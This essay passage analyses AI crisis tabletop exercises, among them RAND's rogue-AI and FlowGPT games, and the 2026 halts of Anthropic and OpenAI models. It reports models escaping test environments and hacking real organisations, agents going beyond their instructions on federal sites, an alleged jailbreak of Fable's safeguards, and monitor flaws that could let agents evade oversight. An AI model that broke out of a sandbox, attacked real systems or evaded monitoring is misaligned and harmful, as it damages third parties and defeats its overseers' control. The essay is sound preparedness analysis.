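The works manager's objection to the laboratory report raised the question of whether a player is offering evidence about the world or only a reason not to decide. By that test, the players' doubts about shutdown were mostly sound. They accepted that the attack had happened and, apparently, that an AI had caused it. They questioned only what their own side could do about it, and the organisers had told them to assume that today's weaknesses remained. Their reasons were also specific enough to check, since an official could find out within weeks whether the government has a list of networked robots or any legal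 power to make their owners switch them off.

Players who deny a scenario's consequences usually overrate their protection, as the hospital manager did with her tankers. The players of Robot Insurgency, by contrast, doubted a safeguard that would have made the problem easier.

Players in the 1995 exercises, which involved human attackers, had reached a similar view. Molander and colleagues found broad agreement that drastic measures such as shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some players doubted that a shutdown would even be possible in a crisis.

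Later research also supports the players. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A government would therefore lack an agreed point to start switching things off and a reliable way to do it.

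Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the Robot Insurgency report, later studied the most extreme measures. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published in November 2025, covers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he had noticed that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". Somani and Vermeer also work at RAND, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement from outsiders would be.

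A sound objection can still help a player avoid a decision. For example, a player may correctly say that the government needs a list of vulnerable systems before it shuts anything down, but this also delays the choice of which city loses its water. The exercise encourages such objections because RAND set out to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had. Smith and colleagues report that players sought a shutdown, but not what each group finally advised the president to do, so readers can't tell whether any group would have ordered one knowing what harm it would cause.

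The facilitator could have found out by agreeing with the doubt and pressing for an answer. She might have said, "You have no list, and half the companies aren't answering the phone. Do you order every driverless car in Los Angeles off the road tonight?" A player who still wanted to wait would have had to justify it.

The closest players came to scenario denial may have been their search for an owner. They wanted a reliable way to find out who had made or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate. Both are sensible questions, because somebody must have built the AI. But they also allow a player to treat agents that nobody controls as the weapon of a foreign government, which national security officials know how to deal with. The second briefing attributed the attack to *uncontrolled* agents, but Smith and colleagues don't report whether anyone went on blaming China after hearing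 it.

### How much four runs can show

The count of participants suggests caution about calling these the views of officials.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 33 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. Seven people in total had served as principals, the most senior category. Still, doubts about shutdown came up both in the run with only officials and in the run with just one, so they probably don't depend much on who is playing.

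The organisers also chose people who were likely to take the subject seriously. They started with offices that worked on AI policy, then added agencies that AI might affect, people whom other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. An official who thinks rogue AI is nonsense is less likely to be invited, or to accept. The absence of reported denial is therefore weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave.

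Smith and colleagues mention in a footnote that they made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, but they don't list the changes. This matters for the finding about shutdown. The scenario's outline of the first turn already has the government considering whether to shut down digital systems, so at least some of the players' interest in the idea may have come from the organisers. If the organisers made it more prominent after the first run, its appearance in later runs would be weaker evidence of the players' own interest.

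RAND's notetakers recorded the key issues, the capabilities that players wanted and the plans (or "playbooks") that the government should write, including capabilities and plans that the discussion only implied. RAND uses the same categories for other scenarios, including the one about biological threats that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. None of the categories is for disbelief. If a player said that the government could never switch off a million robots, notetakers could record a need for a shutdown capability, but they had no obvious place to record that a player found the whole scenario silly.

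The phrase "in all exercises" also sounds stronger than it is. It refers to runs, and a run may qualify because a few people raised a point. Millot and colleagues, who invented the method, decided against a questionnaire partly because percentages might suggest more precision than they could claim. They said their findings had no statistical relevance and claimed only to have identified the main schools of thought.

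RAND could easily have players write down, alone and at the end of the second turn, who they thought was behind the attack and how much of a shutdown they expected to work. The answers would show whether players had accepted the AI as the culprit or still privately suspected someone else.

The organisers plan further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. Comparing these with the first four runs could show which capability matters most. But the new runs would give players the kind of resource that organisers normally try to stop them from inventing. The organisers would need to label it clearly as hypothetical, or players may leave believing that it exists.

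### An AI that everyone knew was hostile

Robot Insurgency is less useful for the harder request, that officials and firms rehearse halting AI systems they consider safe and essential. Its players never had to stop a system that was working normally and that its owners trusted. In the first turn, the machines that players wanted to switch off had already killed people, and in the second, the AI was a confirmed enemy.

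None of the players had to give up their own product, either. They came from government, RAND, universities and think tanks, and the table of players has no category for people from AI companies or firms that run robots. The players who agreed in 1995 that shutting down an infrastructure would be no defence included executives from telecommunications and information systems companies. The two exercises differ in too many other ways for this to prove that executives would resist a shutdown, but RAND could test it by inviting some to play.

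In every run, some players argued for building more AI even with a hostile AI loose. They expected to need AI-enabled defences against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted a plan to keep research and development going during a cyberattack. They may well be right, since human defenders could struggle to keep up with attackers that work at the speed of software. But such a plan would give a government a reason to exempt some AI from any halt, and give every developer a reason to claim that its own system should be exempt.

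## The European exercises of 2026 on a state-backed AI model

RAND Europe ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In RAND's rogue-AI exercises, nobody had to stop a system that its owners trusted. The European exercises came closer to that situation because the players' own government had paid for the AI model at the centre of the crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) lists the issues that dominated all three sessions, and disbelief in the scenario is not among them.

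### The FlowGPT scenario

Each session had 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members, so between 45 and 60 took part overall. They worked through two turns of RAND's Day After method. In the first, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. FlowGPT is one of the most advanced models available, and the state has publicly backed and funded its developer, which gives the players some leverage over the company.

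In the second turn, the players lose their leverage. A competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. A minister can call FlowGPT's makers, but nobody controls the copies of the new model on thousands of private computers. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, developers cannot recall them after release, and users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further or wording their requests to trick it.

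The organisers based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including all three host countries, nominated members of its advisory panel. A German official who doubted that AI could help criminals would have been doubting a report on which Germany's own nominee had advised. This probably helped players accept the scenario, much as consulting the parishes beforehand helped the designers of Hurricane Pam.

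The national champion is a realistic premise too. The French players, at least, could think of a real company, Mistral. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives Mistral as an example of a "national champion enterprise". Under the American programme, groups of companies export AI technology as a package, and Washington could, case by case, let such a foreign company be the lead supplier of the AI model in its home country.

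### What the players considered

The players discussed several ways to protect vulnerable systems, such as restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on critical systems. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. They also discussed using the crisis to win money and political support for lasting preparations.

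Of these options, only restricting access would count as an AI halt. In their published summary, Shamir and colleagues present it as one proposal among others and mention no session that adopted it. They also do not separate the German, Dutch and French discussions, so readers cannot tell whether officials from a country with a real champion were slower to act against the fictional one.

### Turning on a national champion

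Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it and accepting the political and economic damage of restricting a strategic asset. A minister who restricted FlowGPT would have to explain why taxpayers had paid for a model that criminals were using against them.

A cabinet can avoid that moment without disputing the facts. Suppose it meets on a Monday, and the interior minister reports that criminals have used FlowGPT to break into the networks of four hospitals. Everyone believes her. The economy minister, whose department funded the developer, asks how many of the attacks would have happened without FlowGPT. This is a fair question, but only the developer's engineers can answer it. They promise an assessment by Thursday, and the cabinet agrees to meet again then. The economy minister's question has delayed the decision by three days, while the works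 manager in the invented water exercise delayed it by forty minutes by denying the laboratory report.

The players in the real exercises depended on the developer in the same way. They could not reliably assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on assessments that the company volunteered and that might be biased. Asking for more evidence therefore gave control of the timetable to the company with the most to lose, although it usually improves a decision.

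Players thought that public funding and government contracts could give the state leverage to demand more information. That is plausible, but the funding also made it embarrassing for the state to act. The leverage would be easier to use if the government wrote it into the contract before announcing its support, for example as a right to inspect the model and to suspend public access during an investigation. A minister could then defend a suspension more easily, because it would apply an agreed term rather than reverse the government's position.

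The ministers already understand the situation, so a better briefing would not have solved this problem. Their motive is similar to Tepco's when it resisted stricter rules that might undermine its past safety claims in court. A facilitator can take away their reason for waiting by announcing that it is now Thursday, that the developer's assessment has arrived and is inconclusive, and that two more hospitals have lost their networks. She can then ask what the cabinet will do before it goes home. If the economy minister asks for another assessment, the players can at least see that waiting has become their policy.

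### Deciding whether it was a crisis

Players also struggled to decide when the pace and scale of the attacks amounted to a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. Shamir and colleagues found that, without agreed triggers, players debated what they were facing during time they could have used to respond.

The question is hard because companies and public bodies deal with cyberattacks every day, and there is no obvious point at which a rise in their number stops being routine. The answer also determines who has to act. If the attacks are an operational problem, the technical agencies handle them and the cabinet need not decide anything about FlowGPT. An official who privately doubts the scenario can therefore get the result he wants by arguing that the events are real but ordinary. A colleague who accepts the scenario may sincerely make the same argument, and an observer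 would have trouble telling the two apart.

Shamir and colleagues report that players wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance. A hypothetical rule could require the cabinet to meet the same day if attacks using one AI model disrupt emergency care at five hospitals within 48 hours. The cabinet would then either suspend public access to the model for a week or publish its reasons for leaving it available. Officials could count hospitals instead of arguing about what "crisis" means, and the cabinet could still choose either option but would find it hard to avoid a decision. The rule's weak point is that the developer may be the only one able to confirm which model the criminals used.

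The threshold must also fit the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for AI systems that escape human control. Level 0 means normal operation, with no sign of loss of control in research, testing or real use. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. FlowGPT could stay at Level 0 while criminals used it to shut down every hospital in the country, because the model would be doing what its users told it to. A government that had adopted only these levels might therefore underestimate the danger.

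Earlier disasters show that a threshold does not guarantee a quick or correct decision. In March 2011, Japan had legal conditions for declaring a nuclear emergency, but the government took more than an hour to declare one after the industry minister asked for it. Before Katrina, federal officials had a simple but poor test for a catastrophe, which was whether the levees had broken. A government would need to practice using its thresholds as well as write them.

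Somani and colleagues made the same point about missing thresholds in 2025, but Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria co-wrote both that report and the European one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate researchers.

### A reason to have waited

The open-weight competitor in the second turn gives players a respectable argument against restricting FlowGPT, because the criminals would switch to the other model. If the two models are equally capable, the argument is mostly right. The criminals might still lose some time and money, since they would have to run the new model themselves, but the government would suffer serious political damage for a small gain.

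A cabinet that hesitated in the first turn, for good or bad reasons, may conclude that hesitating was wise when it learns that a restriction would not have solved the problem for long. But nobody knew in the first turn that a competitor was coming, and a restriction might have prevented many attacks in the meantime. Facilitators could address this problem by having players write down their decision on FlowGPT, with a reason, before they hear about the competitor. The records would show who had opposed a restriction all along and who changed their mind because of the new model.

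### Viral Uplift: the models or the people

Players in RAND's American exercises on biological threats debated a similar choice, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. In the Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists.

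Their answers depended partly on a further disagreement about whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI only speeds up work that skilled people could do anyway, it makes sense to pursue those people. If it lets people without those skills build a virus, the model matters much more, because the government may not know who they are until it is too late.

Experts disagree about this, but the dispute also leaves room for scenario adjustment, the habit that economists found in their surveys. A player can accept the pandemic but play down AI's part in it until restricting the models seems irrelevant. To check for this, a facilitator could ask each player to write down privately how likely the same group was to have made the virus without AI. A player who writes 80 per cent has a consistent reason to oppose restrictions, but one who writes 5 per cent and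 still opposes them must have another reason, perhaps the harm to science and business, which players also debated.

Concentrating on the culprits has limited value in this scenario. The release was an accident, which deterrence might not have prevented, and arresting one group would leave the others racing. However, restricting AI models during a pandemic could slow the researchers looking for a vaccine. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help whatever the origin of the virus and would not require any AI company to give anything up.

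### Other AI crisis games

RAND has published summaries of other scenarios in the same series. The table compares them with the two above.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What divided or delayed players |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | 3 | Criminals use a state-backed model for cyberattacks | Whether it was a crisis, and the cost of acting against the developer |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus generated by AI causes a pandemic | Whether to restrict models or pursue the people who misuse them |
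| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme, and then an American firm claims a breakthrough | Whether falling behind China was worse than the danger from AI itself |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits anger about AI, then the campaign turns to physical attacks | Who was responsible |

In Two Moonshots, players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for direct government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who worried most about China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

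Players who thought that the first country to build such a system would gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. So officials in a game can be impatient with procedure when the aim is to get ahead. The FlowGPT players, who were considering a possible restriction, got stuck on whether they had a crisis. The games had different players, countries and threats, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it would fit with people demanding more proof before taking measures that have greater drawbacks.

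RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes players who struggled to decide who was attacking and how to respond quickly enough to matter. The scenario blurred together protest, foreign propaganda, computer intrusion and violence against AI infrastructure, and the uncertainty slowed players whether or not they believed the story. In the scenario, China was exploiting Americans' real complaints about lost jobs and AI safety, so players could easily interpret a demand to halt AI as enemy propaganda.

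In April 2025, participants in a Washington simulation received ambiguous intelligence suggesting that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later they learned of signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese breakthrough, which would have given anyone reluctant to stop the laboratory's work a strong argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence and contain the problem. One attendee, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for the situation. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, senior leaders from government, industry and research worked through a scenario on the misuse of AI in biology. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats and organised the exercise, concluded that pragmatic solutions existed.

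In these summaries, the organisers mention no player who refused to pause or shut down a model. The closest recorded case is still the group in RAND's rogue-AI runs who wanted to build more AI while a hostile one was loose. Nobody may have refused, but it seems more likely that facilitators seldom asked for a yes or no. Many organisers also publish nothing. When CISA kept the scenario of its 2024 AI exercise private, Axios described this as standard practice for tabletops.

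### The companies' own rehearsals

AI companies are now running their own exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an October 2026 Axios report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories are privately working through scenarios in which an AI disaster disrupts banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said it does not consider the scenarios inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

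These planners accept that a disaster could happen, and many people in the industry expect a major event within a year. The planners are also preparing for the political reaction, including an attempt by Congress to slow or stop AI development, which they expect to run into serious difficulties. Digi24's *Giganții AI analizează scenarii pentru ziua de după o catastrofă mondială*, a Romanian account of the same report, gives the reasons: legislators may lack the expertise, the world economy depends on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download too many capable models.

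All three obstacles are real, and FlowGPT's designers wrote the last into their second turn. But a company that rehearses how a halt imposed by Congress might fail is not practising how to carry one out. In a more demanding exercise, its managers would have to say which product they would withdraw that night, who has the authority to do it, and what they would tell the customers who rely on it. Neither account mentions such an exercise, though the companies have published no results that would show whether one took place.

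### Nothing to lose

The FlowGPT players faced none of the consequences they discussed. No minister lost an election for withdrawing the model in the exercise, and no investor abandoned the developer. All the players were officials, so none had a product, salary or share price at risk. By contrast, the people on both sides of the US government's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* discusses, had something at stake.

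I think officials would likely be even more reluctant in reality than they were in the game, but the exercises do not prove it. The organisers told the players that the state had backed the developer, so a conscientious player would mention the political consequences simply because they were part of the scenario. In a real crisis, with patients dying and journalists outside, a minister might also find it more dangerous to protect FlowGPT than to suspend it.

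The small number of sessions is another limit. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes three war games in which AI systems played two hostile nuclear powers. The players avoided war until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and that side then used nuclear weapons. The designers say they cannot be sure why their results differed from other people's, because they ran each game only a few times. They add that small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in war gaming. Their results also suggest that the goal players are given may affect what they do. A cabinet told to stop the attacks might treat FlowGPT differently from one told to protect the country's place in the AI industry.

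RAND Europe could measure the effect of the national champion by having half the groups play the existing first turn and the other half play the same turn with a model from a foreign company that the government had never funded. If the second half restricted the model sooner, the organisers could estimate how much of the delay came from the government's attachment to its own product. This would take far more than three sessions, and it still would not show what a real minister would do when a real company's chief executive telephoned.

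## Halts of real AI models in 2026

Players in the RAND Europe games did not face the consequences of restricting an AI model, but in 2026 some officials and companies did. The US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June. OpenAI stopped training its newest models in the summer and again in September, and Anthropic suspended hacking tests and part of its training. These cases show how people behave when a halt harms their own interests, although most of the halts affected work inside a laboratory rather than a service that outsiders relied on.

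### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in the second week of June. It was a version of the company's most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5 itself, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that used export controls to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that to be sure of complying, the company had to switch both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed on. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order was unprecedented, and an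 American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Presumably Anthropic could not tell that evening which of its users were American. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Officials who plan a partial halt should find out beforehand whether the company can carry it out.

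The letter gave no details of the security concern. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that a trusted partner of the government, later identified as Amazon, claimed to have found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that gave the model the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and replied that the demonstration had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It thought perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

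Unlike the works manager in the invented water exercise, Anthropic offered evidence that others could check by trying the same task on a rival's model. It also obeyed the order that day while objecting to it, which is what a control cell wants from a player who disputes an inject. But the company was judging its own product and had a great deal to lose. The government withheld its reasons, as the umpire in Rubel's essay did, which made the dispute harder to settle.

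On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Gold describes the risks the two sides worked on as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the order removed a real danger.

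The FlowGPT players wanted agreed thresholds and a developer's assessment before they would act, but the real officials acted without agreed thresholds, on a partner's tip, within days of the release. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a scheme for vetting advanced models before release, but developers could choose whether to take part, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

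Anthropic was already out of favour in Washington, so the speed of the halt does not show that governments will readily halt a model they have backed. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove limits on the military's use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court has since ruled against that label. Within about half a year of Hegseth's declaration, another part of the government punished Anthropic for not restricting its models enough.

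### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. Fortune reported that smaller training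 runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model that had played no part in the escape, might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra until it could move it to more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking abilities.

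The second pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, so the pause would have begun on 20 September. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Perhaps the company stopped training five days before it told the public.

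OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. As in Locked Shields, real attacks determined whether the defences held.

OpenAI still decided for itself when it was ready to resume training. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

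One of OpenAI's August rules addresses the problem that held up the FlowGPT players, who spent their time debating whether they had a crisis. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still debating whether the breach is real. The rule depends on the teams correctly identifying false alarms. In Anthropic's training, staff sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use too long.

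### Test environments that were not isolated

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, which began two days later. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

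Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, but neither company knew this. Irregular also tested OpenAI's models, and on 29 July it told OpenAI about a similar case, in which a model had broken into a real website because the environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

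Other incidents had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had isolated the environment, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

The developers had not denied that their models could be dangerous, since they ran the tests to measure that danger. But like the hospital manager counting on her tankers, they assumed a safeguard was in place. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the environment. Officials and companies in Japan also left safeguards unexamined under the nuclear safety myth, but they had legal reasons not to look, whereas nothing suggests that Anthropic or Irregular avoided checking on purpose.

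The hacking tests were also exercises with a scenario, but the trouble came from a model holding on to the scenario for too long, whereas players in crisis exercises more often give it up too early. Anthropic examined the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was on the real internet, then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated. Opus 4.7, an older model, continued the attack even after its reasoning had identified the target as real. The newest of the three stopped once its reasoning had done so. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents.

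It now asks evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," and not as facts about the environment. Organisers of exercises for people could do the same. If a controller wrongly tells players that the telephones in the room are dummies, a player who believes it may call a real ambulance. An instruction not to call anyone outside the building protects the public even if the controller is wrong about the telephones.

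Besides wrong instructions, Anthropic blames what it calls recklessness, meaning that a model was willing to do real harm to complete a narrow task. It conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals before the Hugging Face break-in could have triggered an earlier response. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

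Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026) that companies present escapes as things that happened to them. But a person, she writes, lowered the safety limits for the test, designed the sealed environment and supplied the tool that reached the internet. This is a fair reply to anyone who describes an escape as if no one caused it, and it fits the Irregular incidents especially well, since someone could have found the open connection by checking. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

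Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and most of that training had resumed by 31 August. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the training pause more important because it was plausibly much more expensive, though it seems smaller than OpenAI's.

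Some halts had causes other than public embarrassment. In April, before anyone had discovered the break-ins, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because its staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults and reinstated those only after repair. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, which made it harder to declare the problem solved out of impatience.

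### Who resisted and who asked for a slower pace

President Trump made the most prominent case against slowing down, saying in late September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that critics wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". The Los Angeles Times also reports that he considers fears about AI overblown. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, names the race with China as a big reason Washington has hesitated to set rules.

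The argument about China has some force, because if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the danger remains and the United States has less influence over it. Players faced the same problem with the open-weight competitor in the FlowGPT game. But the argument is stronger against a long halt than a short one. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days would hardly use up a lead as large as the one Trump claimed, and a Chinese advance would not have fixed OpenAI's faulty test environments. Trump's doubt about the danger is a separate argument, and the break-ins are more direct evidence against it, although no one has reported physical harm from them.

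AI companies resisted halts they had not chosen. Anthropic contested the June order, and in February it had withdrawn its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners, but it said this should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A company could sincerely object to officials deciding, case by case, which firms get a valuable product, even if it thought the product was dangerous.

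Halting was also expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model used about a fifth as much computing power as running it. In its complaint about the June order, Anthropic stressed that the government had recalled a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Neither company said how much its halts cost, so readers can't compare the cost with the danger.

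Yet many of the same people wanted everyone to slow down. More than 1,300 senior employees of the big technology companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to create tools to help slow AI development. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported it. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had also advised the US government's AI testing centre, told CNN there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman.

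Siskind asks why companies warn loudly about catastrophe while they keep accelerating. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the field, which needs an agreement between government and industry that outsiders can verify. It wants a lawful mechanism for such coordination "as soon as possible". The position is coherent, because a company that stops alone may only lose customers to a less careful rival. It is also convenient, since a company can support a general slowdown for years without slowing down itself.

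The summer's pauses are therefore better evidence of the companies' intentions than the letter. OpenAI held back its largest run for weeks and delayed a product it wanted to sell, though no law required it to. It has also said it expects to "hit pause" again. But the company chose the pause's scope and length and the test for ending it. The signatories wanted a system in which someone else could make those choices, and Trump has shown little interest in providing one. He did agree with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to share information on AI dangers, which a verified slowdown would also require.

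### Stopping training and stopping a service

The table separates the halts by who had to do without something.

| Halt | What stopped | Who went without | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's order, 12 June | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers | 18 days, or 14 for some American users of Mythos |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | The company's researchers | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
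| Anthropic, from 23 July | Hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Researchers and outside testers | Several weeks for most of the training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | The company's staff | 11 days |

When a company stops a training run, it loses time and money, but its customers can keep using its existing models, and it can later resume the run where it left off. Stopping a service is harder because it harms people who had no part in the decision, and the harm may begin within minutes.

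Only the June order took a working service away from customers. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable had been on general release for less than a week, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether any hospital, bank or power company was using either model. The users with the most to lose were probably the partners Anthropic had first given Mythos so they could secure critical software. The order was meant to improve security, but it may have interrupted some of that work for two weeks.

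Later withdrawals could be much more disruptive. Anthropic has announced an alliance with DXC Technology, an IT services company, to integrate its Claude models into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Suppose a bank uses such a model to screen payments for fraud, and the developer has to switch it off at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The bank's managers must let payments through unchecked, hold them all until Monday, or go back to an older program they may have already removed. An exercise could give them that choice without asking anyone to believe that the model is dangerous, since the June order affected customers who had been given no reason to think so.

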